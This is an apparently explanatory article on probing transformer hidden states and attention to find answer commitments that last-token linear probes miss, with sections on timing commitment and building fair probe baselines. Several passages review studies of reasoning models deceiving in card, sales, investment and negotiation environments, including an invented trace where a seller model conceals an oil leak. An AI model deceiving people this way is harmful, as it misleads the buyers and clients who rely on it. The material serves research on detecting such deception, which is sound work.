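# Probing attention and earlier tokens for commitments that last-token linear probes miss in language models

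## What a last-token linear probe reads and what it can miss

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each new token, it computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token already in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such models, often want to know whether hidden states encode a particular property, such as the answer the model will eventually give or whether it will deceive the person it is dealing with. Their standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from hidden states. The most common kind is the last-token linear probe, a linear classifier whose only input is the hidden state at the final token of a prompt, sentence or unfinished text.

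Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. At some point in that text, a model commits to its answer, meaning that further generation no longer changes it, whether or not the text mentions a decision. Researchers can time this commitment by cutting the reasoning short or by resampling the rest of it. If a last-token probe finds nothing at a point where the model has committed, the commitment must be somewhere the probe does not cover or in a form it cannot detect. Where it could be depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, stores and moves information.

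### The grid of hidden states

A transformer's computation forms a grid, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Let h(l, i) stand for the hidden state at layer l and position i. The bottom row contains the embeddings, vectors that represent the individual tokens before any processing. Each layer then updates every column by addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

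h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + head outputs at i + feedforward output at i

The running sum in a column is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes back by adding a vector. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The feedforward block works on one position at a time, so only the attention heads carry information from one column to another.

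A head does this in two steps. From the hidden states of the layer below, it computes a query vector q(i) for the current position, and a key k(j) and a value v(j) for every position j up to and including i. Queries and keys set the weights, and the weights then mix the values:

a(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i)·k(j) / √d ]

head output at i = W × Σ a(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors and W is the head's output matrix. The softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The head's output is the vector it adds to the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source positions is separable from the content moved. The same pattern can therefore deliver quite different content on two prompts.

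Because attention is restricted to j ≤ i, later tokens never alter earlier hidden states, and the rest of the argument depends on this. The hidden states at position 3 stay the same while the model writes its 400th token, and heads at all later positions can still read them. However, a head in layer l reads the states of layer l−1, so if a piece of information first appears at position 3 in layer 20, only heads from layer 21 upwards can read it.

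### The probe

For a yes-or-no property, the linear probe is logistic regression on one hidden state:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Researchers collect hidden states with known labels and choose the direction w and the offset b that minimise the cross-entropy error, without changing the model. This amounts to looking for a flat boundary with the "yes" states on one side and the "no" states on the other. With several possible answers, a softmax replaces the sigmoid.

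*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, dates the earliest studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings. The linear version and the name come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which probed image classifiers at many layers. In one of them, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last. A layer cannot add information about the image that the layer below lacked, so Alain and Bengio explain the drop as a change in the information's form. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could not interpret it quickly enough to escape. A linear probe measures how close information is to a directly usable form, so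 it can miss information that is present.

### Why the last token is the usual choice

There are two good reasons to probe the last token. Attention heads at that position can attend to every earlier position, and the model predicts the next token from that position's final-layer hidden state. The unembedding matrix converts this hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, so if the next token is the answer, the hidden state must encode the answer.

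Neither reason guarantees that the last token encodes an answer the model will give two hundred tokens later. The model may be able to fetch information from earlier tokens that the last token's activations do not contain. An attention head fetches information only where its queries and keys match, and the model is trained to predict text, which at most positions has little to do with the final answer.

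Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how closely such readings track the word about to appear. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, and trained a small probe to score each candidate against the hidden state. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 85.7% one token before the answer and fell to 38.9% two tokens after it. Just before the model named a wrong candidate in passing, a probe trained to predict that upcoming name was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe trained on the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%.

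These figures show that a last-token state can carry a lot of information about the next word and almost none about the answer. They do not show a hidden commitment, because the model may not have settled on an answer to these puzzles yet. The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested a larger model on multiple-choice exam questions, using a probe that covered every position in the reasoning. The final answer was then much easier to decode than the next candidate mentioned. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, and Han and colleagues do not claim to know which change reversed the result.

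The last token is also not always the best place to probe when a property is spread over a whole passage. The research group EleutherAI compared probes on the last token with probes on the average of all tokens, and which type did better depended on the collection of datasets.

### How a decision can wait at an earlier position

The case for looking elsewhere runs as follows.

1. At some position the model computes a value that fixes its eventual answer, and a layer adds this value to the residual stream there.
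2. The hidden state at that position never changes afterwards, and heads in higher layers can read it from any later position.
3. The tokens that come next do not depend on the value, so the model has no need to copy it into their columns.
4. At the answer token a head fetches the value, and the model answers accordingly.
5. At every position in between, the model has committed, yet a probe on the local hidden state may score at chance.

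The architecture permits steps 1 and 4 and guarantees step 2. The argument could fail at step 3, which is an empirical matter, because a model might well carry its decision forward at every token, even where the decision isn't needed.

Research on planning bears on this indirectly. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways an early hidden state can come to help a later prediction. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features because they will help later, even though they are useless for the current token. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help now also happen to help later. The experiments pointed to breadcrumbs in small models such as GPT-2 and to a larger role for pre-caching as models grow. A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), trained linear maps from a hidden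 state to tokens up to five places ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less to these forecasts than features with an immediate use. If breadcrumbs dominate, there is no particular reason to expect a filler token to encode a distant answer, which supports step 3. However, five tokens is a short distance, and neither paper studies commitments in long reasoning.

In DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe reading a single position predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, while a probe that pools over positions did so 87.98% of the time. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap to the answer not being held at every token. The last token alone can still carry usable signal. In *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), classifiers using only the last token predicted the sentence boundaries at which deception suddenly became much more likely. In settings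 absent from the training data, their AUROC was between 0.645 and 0.714, depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) These classifiers were boosted decision trees, so the result does not show how well a linear probe would do.

### A worked example

In an example text of eight tokens, a layer writes a decision bit s at position 3 along some direction u of the residual stream, where s is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Positions 4 to 7 are filler words that stay the same whatever the decision. Position 8 is the cue "Answer:". In a later layer, one head has a query at position 8 that matches the key at position 3.

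Suppose the match gives a score of 6 for position 3 and 0 for the other seven positions. The softmax weight on position 3 is then e^6 / (e^6 + 7), or about 0.98. The head adds roughly 0.98·s times an output direction to the column at position 8, and the unembedding turns this into "yes" or "no".

A probe at position 3 with w = u separates the two cases perfectly if it sits at or above the layer that wrote the bit. At positions 4 to 7 the hidden states are identical for both values of s, so no w and b can separate them, and the best the probe can do on balanced data is output p = 0.5 every time. At position 8 the probe's accuracy is at chance below the fetching head and near-perfect above it. Someone who had only a last-token probe and moved it along as the text grew would date the decision to position 8. But if they cut the text after position 5 and appended "Answer:", the model would give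 the answer fixed at position 3.

In real models, a faint copy of the bit may leak into filler positions. If a filler position attends to position 3 with a weight of 0.02, and background variation in the same direction has a standard deviation of 1, the class means differ by 0.04 standard deviations and the best AUROC along that direction is about 0.51. Even a researcher who already knew the right direction would need roughly ten thousand test prompts to distinguish this from guessing.

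### What each location predicts

If the commitment is stored at an earlier token, as in the example, the same kind of linear probe should succeed when applied to that token at the right layer. It should fail at the last token until an attention head copies the information there.

An attention head writes its output into the residual stream at the current position, so a last-token probe in that layer can in principle read it. The probe can still miss it, because another component may cancel the signal or unrelated variation may obscure it. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. A probe on the head's output alone avoids much of this interference, and should do better than one on the full hidden state if the head carries the signal.

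The attention pattern combines the last token's query with the keys of all the other tokens, so it can shift when a model commits even if the last token's own state hardly changes. In the worked example, a classifier given only the pattern at position 8 could detect that the model is fetching something from position 3, but not whether the answer will be "yes" or "no", because the pattern would be the same for both. Patterns also leave out the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, so a position with a large weight can contribute very little.

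A distributed representation is spread across several positions, heads or layers, and no single one carries it well. Probes on each one alone should therefore be weak, while a joint probe should be strong. For example, if the "yes" and "no" states differ by half a standard deviation at each of sixteen positions, with independent noise, a probe on any one position reaches an AUROC of about 0.64, while a probe on the sum of the sixteen signals reaches 0.92. Weak but above-chance results at the last token fit both a distributed representation and a faint leak from one earlier position equally well, and only probing the other positions can distinguish the two.

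A probe can also fail because the model has not committed, or because the probe's training went wrong. When Han and colleagues tried to match their two experiments, the probe for the next candidate did not train reliably, and they warn against taking such a failure as evidence that the information is absent.

### Present, readable and used

Three claims about a hidden state are easy to confuse: that it contains a piece of information, that a linear probe can read that information, and that the model uses it.

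A property is present in a hidden state if the two are statistically dependent or, in Belinkov's terms, if their mutual information is above zero. This condition is easy to meet over the whole grid of positions and layers. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the text so far determines the answer, so the embeddings taken together already contain it in some form, and presence is informative only for a particular position and layer.

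Information is readable if a linear probe for it beats chance on examples outside the probe's training data. Readable information must be present, but information can also be present without being readable. For example, suppose a model stores one coin flip at position 2 and another at position 3, and answers "yes" when they match. A linear probe for the answer is at chance on either position alone and on both together, because no flat boundary separates matching pairs from mismatched ones. A feedforward block at the answer token can easily combine the two flips because it is not linear. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) interprets low probe accuracy as a sign that the information is either missing or not linearly accessible. Some of the early probing papers that Belinkov quotes drew the stronger conclusion that the information was not represented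 at all.

A probe score cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe decodes, because use is a causal claim. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word. For evidence of use, they require an intervention that changes the internal state, with everything else held fixed, and thereby alters the output. In the eight-token example, suppose the layer at position 3 also wrote a second copy of the bit along a direction that no head reads. A probe would decode that copy perfectly, but erasing it would not change the output. Flipping the first copy, along u, would change the model's "yes" to a "no".

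## Define and time the commitment

If a last-token probe scores at chance, it may have missed a commitment, or the model may not have committed yet. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to measure commitment from the model's behaviour and not with another probe, because a comparison of probes at different locations is only fair if none of them produced the label they are tested against.

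Behavioural measures all work by cutting the text at some point and testing what the model would do from there. They differ in how much freedom the model has after the cut, and this difference is enough to place the same commitment at quite different points in the text.

### Resampling the rest of the text

The most direct measure lets the model carry on from the same point many times. Merrill and Srivastava fix a reasoning trace up to the end of sentence k, sample 50 continuations, and count how many end in deception:

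p(k) = (continuations that end deceptively) / 50

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k−1)

They call a sentence boundary a deceptive commitment juncture if Δ(k) is above 0.3, and an honest one if it is below −0.3. The sentence at the boundary counts because holding it fixed changes the outcomes of the continuations, even if the sentence itself contains no lie.

No human could judge each of the tens of millions of continuations, so Merrill and Srivastava built five environments in which one party has private information and gains by misleading the other. They never prompt for deception, and they use the environment's hidden state to determine whether an action was deceptive.

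| Environment | What counts as deceptive | Deceptive traces with a juncture, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff (card game) | At least one face-down card does not match the rank the player claims | 26.1% to 44.4% |
| Maze Guide | The guide, who earns more from a longer route, recommends a move off the shortest path | 17.2% to 81.8% |
| Investment Advisor | The advisor recommends the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest volatility | 2.2% to 64.5% |
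| Car Sales | The seller conceals a known defect when the buyer asks about it | 14.5% to 78.3% |
| Offer Negotiation | The candidate claims a higher competing job offer that does not exist | 2.0% to 57.9% |

The four models were GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each starting state, Merrill and Srivastava sampled several responses and kept one honest and one deceptive response if both occurred. This produced 100,000 traces, half of them deceptive. It also excluded states in which a model always or never deceives, so the corpus covers only starting states from which the model could respond either way.

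Traces average 43 to 70 sentences depending on the model, so testing a prefix at every sentence would take a lot of compute. Instead, a binary search looks for the earliest prefix of a deceptive trace with p(k) above 0.5. In each of eight further rounds, the procedure tests a prefix midway between the two neighbouring tested prefixes with the largest rise in p(k). It tests 14 or 15 prefixes per trace on average, and the work still took about six weeks on 24 GPUs and generated 91.5 billion tokens. If p(k) rises above 0.5, falls below it and rises above it again, the binary search can end at the later crossing, and the earlier juncture may go unrecorded.

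The threshold of 0.3 comes from sampling noise. A rate estimated from 50 yes-or-no outcomes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/50), which is largest at p = 0.5:

√(0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.071

The standard error of a difference between two such estimates is then at most

√(0.071² + 0.071²) ≈ 0.10

so a change of 0.3 is at least three standard errors. Two prefixes with the same true rate of 0.5 would show a rise this large about once in a thousand comparisons. The deceptive traces contain roughly 730,000 tested prefixes, so noise could account for perhaps 700 false junctures in them, while about 17,600 of these traces have a juncture. The search does favour lucky estimates, because it goes where the observed rise is largest, but noise is not the main weakness of the threshold. The calculation shows that a change of 0.3 is probably real. It gives no reason to call a change of 0.3 a commitment and a change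 of 0.2 something less. About two thirds of the changes above 0.1 lie between 0.1 and 0.2, and only a small tail exceeds 0.3.

Merrill and Srivastava also checked whether 50 samples are enough, using 100 short Bluff traces with 100 continuations at every sentence. When they recomputed the rates from random subsets of 50, they recovered 94.4% of the large jumps to within one sentence, compared with 74.0% for subsets of 10. Each subset came from the same 100 continuations used as the reference, so a fresh set of 50 would agree somewhat less. The sampling temperature also affects the rates, because a lower temperature makes continuations more alike. The paper reports a temperature of 0.7 in the main text and 0.5 in an appendix.

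Across all environments, the share of deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture ranges from 16.0% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. On average, the first one comes between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. In three of the four models, most deceptive traces have no juncture, but the model may still have committed in them. A rate that climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 never meets the threshold, and neither does a rate that was already 0.9 before the first sentence. A researcher who treats traces without junctures as uncommitted would therefore train a probe on wrong labels.

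Two studies with paid online workers tested whether people see the same turning points. In one, workers read a snippet that either stopped just before the detected sentence or included it, then predicted what the model would do. The majority verdict was "deceptive" for 26.1% of the shorter snippets and 78.7% of the longer ones. In the other, workers marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. They chose "no clear decision yet" in 34.2% of responses. When they picked a sentence, the majority agreed with the detected one 96.8% of the time, although individual workers agreed less often (63% to 88%, depending on the model). These results support the labels, but they also mean that many junctures are places where readers can see the decision in the text, so the junctures are less useful for studying commitments that readers can't see there.

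The labels also record actions, not intentions. Merrill and Srivastava concede that in Maze Guide, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is just a poor choice.

### Forcing an answer

Forced answering replaces the sampled continuations with an immediate answer. Researchers were already using it in 2023 to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues cut a trace at some step, close the reasoning section, and start the answer so that the next token should be an option letter. A softmax over the model's scores for the four letters then gives a probability for each option.

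The natural date for the commitment is the first cut at which the forced answer matches the model's final answer and continues to match at every later cut. Each cut takes only a short extra computation, whereas Boppana and colleagues say thorough resampling may require too much computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

They applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and compared it with a second language model that guessed the final answer from the reasoning so far. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam that mainly tests recall, forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, forced answers started much less accurate and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at about the same pace as the second model's guesses.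 So when a model commits to an answer depends heavily on how hard the question is for that model.

Forced answering is off-policy, which is a weakness because it puts the model in a situation its own generation would rarely produce, such as stopping mid-calculation to fill in a letter. In the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, just when the model was getting closer to its real answer. A probe on the same traces showed no such fall. Boppana and colleagues suspect that these models made up a plausible answer from whatever they were computing at the time. The four probabilities also always sum to one, so a model with no preference still produces a top answer.

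### No guess, a mid-guess or a final guess

Adding a confidence threshold leaves room for indecision. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, split a trace into n sentences and force an answer before the first sentence and after every one. A checker compares each forced answer A(i) with A(n), the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. They also record a confidence p(i) and set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence with all of it:

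τ = p(0) + ½ (p(n) − p(0))

Each sentence then gets one of three labels:

- no-guess, if p(i) is at or below τ
- mid-guess, if p(i) is above τ but A(i) differs from A(n)
- final-guess, if p(i) is above τ and A(i) matches A(n)

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p(i) − p(i−1). Finding it requires n + 1 forced answers per trace, which takes so much compute that Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to predict the labels.

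They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces for one mathematics benchmark, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually stands out. Google's Gemma 4 often reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

The way Scalena and colleagues selected traces contributes to this pattern. They dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filter removes many of the recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitments, and it guarantees that confidence rises substantially at some point in each remaining trace.

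The definition of p(i) is also inconsistent. The main text defines it as the model's confidence in its current answer, while an appendix defines it as the probability of the final answer's first token. The label "mid-guess" makes sense only under the main text's definition, since a model that is sure of a different answer would usually give the final one a low probability. But under that definition, the largest rise can mark the arrival of a wrong guess that the model later abandons. The appendix's definition avoids this problem, but it overstates confidence in the final answer when a different current guess starts with the same token, as 49 and 420 may both start with "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such collisions, which were about 9% of traces on average but 57% for Gemma 4 on one set of competition problems.

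The halfway threshold is a choice too. They varied it from 30% to 70% of the gap between p(0) and p(n), and a higher threshold always turned some mid-guesses into no-guesses. On logic puzzles, confident wrong guesses remained common even at 70%.

To test the boundary, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. The comparison is uneven because the model could still read the unaltered derivation in the second condition. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. Later text can evidently still overturn an answer that looks settled, so "committed"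 here means stable under the model's own continuation, but not necessarily under other continuations.

### A preference over a fixed set of answers

Sentence-level labels cannot date a commitment to a token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compute a score at every token instead. They specify a set of possible answers and, for each answer, one or more phrases that express it. The score S of a phrase is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole phrase as its next words. With several phrases per answer, their probabilities add up. For a yes-or-no question, the preference is

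δ = S(yes) − S(no)

and the probability of "yes" relative to "no" is sigmoid(δ). The commitment time is the first token at which the preferred answer matches the eventual one, |δ| is at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), and the preference never switches again before the answer appears in the text. The lead is the number of tokens between this point and the appearance of the answer.

This measure avoids a problem with resampling. Zhang and colleagues generated text greedily, always taking the most probable next token. A greedy model that continues from any point in its own text reproduces the rest exactly, so resampling without randomness would make every model appear committed from its first token.

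They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions with a five-line template that ends in a verdict. In three versions of a task about whether a sum is even, the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens and the mean lead was 17 to 20 tokens. In a task that compares two sums, the lead was 31 out of about 37 tokens. Raising the threshold on |δ| from 2 to 8 shortened the lead to 21 tokens in the comparison task and to between 14 and 16 in the others.

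It is less clear how much of the lead is hidden from a reader. The template for the main task puts the total on the third line and "even" or "odd" on the fourth, but the program only detects the answer from the verdict on the fifth, so a person reading along would know the answer earlier. The median lead in this task was 10 tokens, well below the mean of 17, so in many responses the preference may have settled only after the total was written. This explanation fits the comparison task less well, because the preference there settled near the start of the response. However, a model with a strong built-in bias towards "yes" would also count as committed from the first token whenever it ended up answering "yes".

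The measure is closer to forced answering than it looks. Suppose the phrases are "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". Each score is then the log-probability of "Verdict:" plus the log-probability of the word after it. The first term is the same in both and cancels in the subtraction:

δ = log P(yes | text so far + "Verdict:") − log P(no | text so far + "Verdict:")

This is exactly what a forced answer with the suffix "Verdict:" would give. The cancellation also hides a warning sign, since δ is the same whether the model was about to write "Verdict:" or would almost never have written it there. The calculation requires at least two phrase scores per token, or over 31,000 in total for the 352 responses in the main experiments.

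The model was right 84% of the time in the comparison task, but its last preference before the verdict matched its verdict in every response. Eight wrong responses met the full definition of commitment, with a mean lead of about 19 tokens. If Zhang and colleagues had used the correct answer as the label, these commitments would have counted as failures to commit, and a probe that read them accurately would have scored lower. Scalena and colleagues also compare each guess with the model's own final answer, although correctness affects which traces they choose.

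### Commitment steps as entropy spikes

In research on hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, "commitment" has another sense. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, start from the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is near zero at most steps, where grammar or the preceding words leave little choice, and spikes at a few. The paper describes these spikes as commitment steps, but its analysis uses the term for the step at which the model starts to write its answer. Qwen3.5-9B started writing its answer at the highest-entropy step in only 20% of 500 full-sentence responses.

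Under this definition, a model cannot commit before it begins to write the answer, so the definition excludes the hidden commitments that the other measures are meant to detect. High entropy also does not show that the answer is still undecided. In one of Yeom and colleagues' examples, the model assigned a total probability of 0.50 to the correct answer, Saint Basil's Cathedral, split mainly among the first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C", but the most likely single token was the wrong continuation "Mos", at 0.31.

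Their main result is that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at this step. However, this probability covers only the answer's first token. In about 80% of these cases, the model started with a token that fits the correct answer and then continued differently, for example writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. This is the collision problem again, since the probability of "Adam" doesn't distinguish between the two names. Without such cases, the share falls to between 3% and 10% of all hallucinations. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so it cannot serve as a label for what the model has committed to.

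### One trace, several dates

An invented trace from Car Sales shows how much the dates can differ. The seller reasons for eight sentences and then conceals an oil leak. The second column gives the resampled rate, and the third gives the forced probability of "conceal" versus "disclose".

| Sentences kept | Continuations that conceal | Forced probability of "conceal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
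| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Plain forced answering dates the commitment to sentence 2, where "conceal" becomes the most probable answer and remains so. Its forced probability rises most at sentence 4, where it also first exceeds the halfway threshold of 0.57. The only juncture is at sentence 5, with a change of 0.38. At sentence 7, the forced probabilities first meet the requirement that |δ| reach 2. By Yeom and colleagues' definition, the model commits only when it writes the action itself.

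At sentence 4, the model would probably conceal the leak if it had to act at once, yet 60% of its continuations end in disclosure. If commitment means that further generation no longer changes the outcome, resampling tests for it. But a juncture marks only a sharp change, and the outcome can remain unsettled after it. After sentence 5, about one in five continuations still ends in disclosure. A stricter label would require nearly all continuations to agree. Even if all 50 of 50 sampled continuations agree, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 0.94 at 95% confidence.

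Suppose a last-token probe starts to predict "conceal" after sentence 5. That is three sentences later than the commitment time given by the forced answer, so a researcher might look for a commitment stored at an earlier token. But it is two sentences earlier than the time given by the |δ| threshold. The evidence that the probe missed a commitment is much stronger if it fails at a point where the resampled continuations already agree.

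## Build a fair last-token baseline and fix the rules of comparison

Even when resampled continuations all agree, a last-token probe can fail because researchers placed it at the wrong layer or trained it on too few examples. If a probe at another location then scores higher, the comparison shows only that the last-token probe was poor. Researchers should therefore build the best last-token probe the data allow before concluding that the commitment is stored elsewhere.

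### Which last token?

Researchers use "last token" for at least four positions:

- the end of the prompt, which in a chat model is usually a formatting marker that the software adds after the user's question
- the last token before the reasoning, which comes later if the researcher supplies an opening phrase
- the last token of a sentence within the reasoning, where Merrill and Srivastava place their classifiers
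- the token just before the answer

The answer token is useless for this purpose because its hidden state starts from the embedding of the answer, so a probe there can read the answer from the input.

A probe's failure at one of these positions is weak evidence that probes will fail at the others. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), linear probes predicted whether a reasoning model would give a harmful response. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 50 before the reasoning began to between 75 and 80 after it ended, so probing only at the start would have found little.

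Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, saw a similar rise in a 3-million-parameter transformer. They trained it from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. Its small size let them probe at operands, operators, results and backtracking steps. Probes for whether the final expression would be correct were above chance early in the solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end. A model can only partly predict correctness while it is still searching, so the rise does not mean that early positions contain a decision that the probes miss.

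It also matters which token ends the sentence. It can be a full stop, a question mark or a token that merges a full stop with a line break. If deceptive sentences end in question marks more often than honest ones, a probe can score above chance by detecting the punctuation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by probing the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:". Every prompt has the same colon there, so any difference between the hidden states must come from earlier tokens.

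### Layer, penalty and split

Whether a probe finds the answer can depend on which layer it reads. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared transformers trained with and without a chain of thought. In those trained without one, a probe could not decode the final answer in the early layers, but its accuracy rose through the middle layers and peaked near the output. In those trained with one, accuracy was high at every layer once the reasoning was in the context. Probing only an early layer would therefore have missed an answer that the first group does compute. Probing only the final layer might miss it too, because the hidden state there serves to predict the next token. Training a separate probe at every layer avoids both problems.

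Each probe also needs a penalty on large weights. A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers, and with 400 training examples some flat boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore minimise

cross-entropy error + λ‖w‖²

and choose λ by testing a range of values on validation data. If λ is too small, the probe fits noise, and if it is too large, the penalty flattens real signals as well. The best value can differ between layers because the scale of the hidden states does, so each layer should have its own search.

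Training, validation and test sets should contain different questions. If each question contributes 20 prefixes of its reasoning and a researcher splits the prefixes at random, nearly every test question will also appear in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorising each question's label. The honest and deceptive traces that Merrill and Srivastava keep for each starting state should likewise go in the same set. Nwadike and colleagues chose all their probe settings on validation data and reported results only on 16,114 separate test traces.

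Splitting by question also determines how to calculate the uncertainty. For a probe with no information, the standard error of the AUROC with n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

With 100 of each, the formula gives √(201 / 120,000), or about 0.041. If each of these 200 questions contributes 20 prefixes, applying the formula to all 4,000 rows gives 0.009. But prefixes of the same question share a label and have similar hidden states, so the true figure may be close to 0.041. A bootstrap accounts for this dependence if it resamples whole questions. Each resample draws 200 questions with replacement and recomputes the AUROC from all their prefixes. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the AUROCs gives the confidence interval.

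### Control tasks and shuffled data

A high score can come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with labels that have no linguistic meaning. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags from a hidden state of ELMo, a language model built on an older, recurrent architecture. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. A probe can then succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

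selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could also memorise most of the control task's random tags. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain a probe, did not help. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

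Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage comes from easier access to the identity of each word. They also found that a linear probe on an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3%. An accuracy of 96% alone is therefore poor evidence that training taught the network anything about grammar.

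There are two objections to the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the control task without any learned parameters, by returning the tag seen in training for a known word and the most common tag for an unknown one. The task may therefore be too trivial to show how a probe handles real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a part-of-speech control on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. So control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, and a location can have low selectivity simply because it preserves word identity well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, rightly concludes only that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe used the property itself or a spurious feature.

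A control task designed for words has to be adapted for commitments, because questions do not recur the way words do. If a researcher gives each question a random answer and splits by question, any probe should score at chance on the test set. This control can detect leaks, since a score clearly above chance means information about the test questions got into the training set, but it cannot measure memorisation. To measure memorisation, the researcher has to assign the random labels according to something that appears in both sets, such as the subject of the question or the last word of the sentence.

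Repeating the full procedure many times with the real labels shuffled among the questions shows how high the best score gets by chance. Shuffling preserves the balance of classes and all the correlations between layers.

To test whether vocabulary alone predicts the answer, the researcher scrambles the words of each question, runs the model on the result, and trains a new probe to predict the original answer. One of Cox and colleagues' tasks asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and their example mentions both Iwo Jima and an iPhone. Those words reveal the answer in any order. The answer to a logic puzzle about which of three books is leftmost depends on word order, so scrambling should remove the signal.

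A label can also correlate with position in the text. Deceptive junctures come on average more than halfway through the reasoning, so a classifier given only the sentence number may beat chance. A probe on hidden states must outperform that classifier before its score counts as evidence about decisions.

### An answer readable before the reasoning starts

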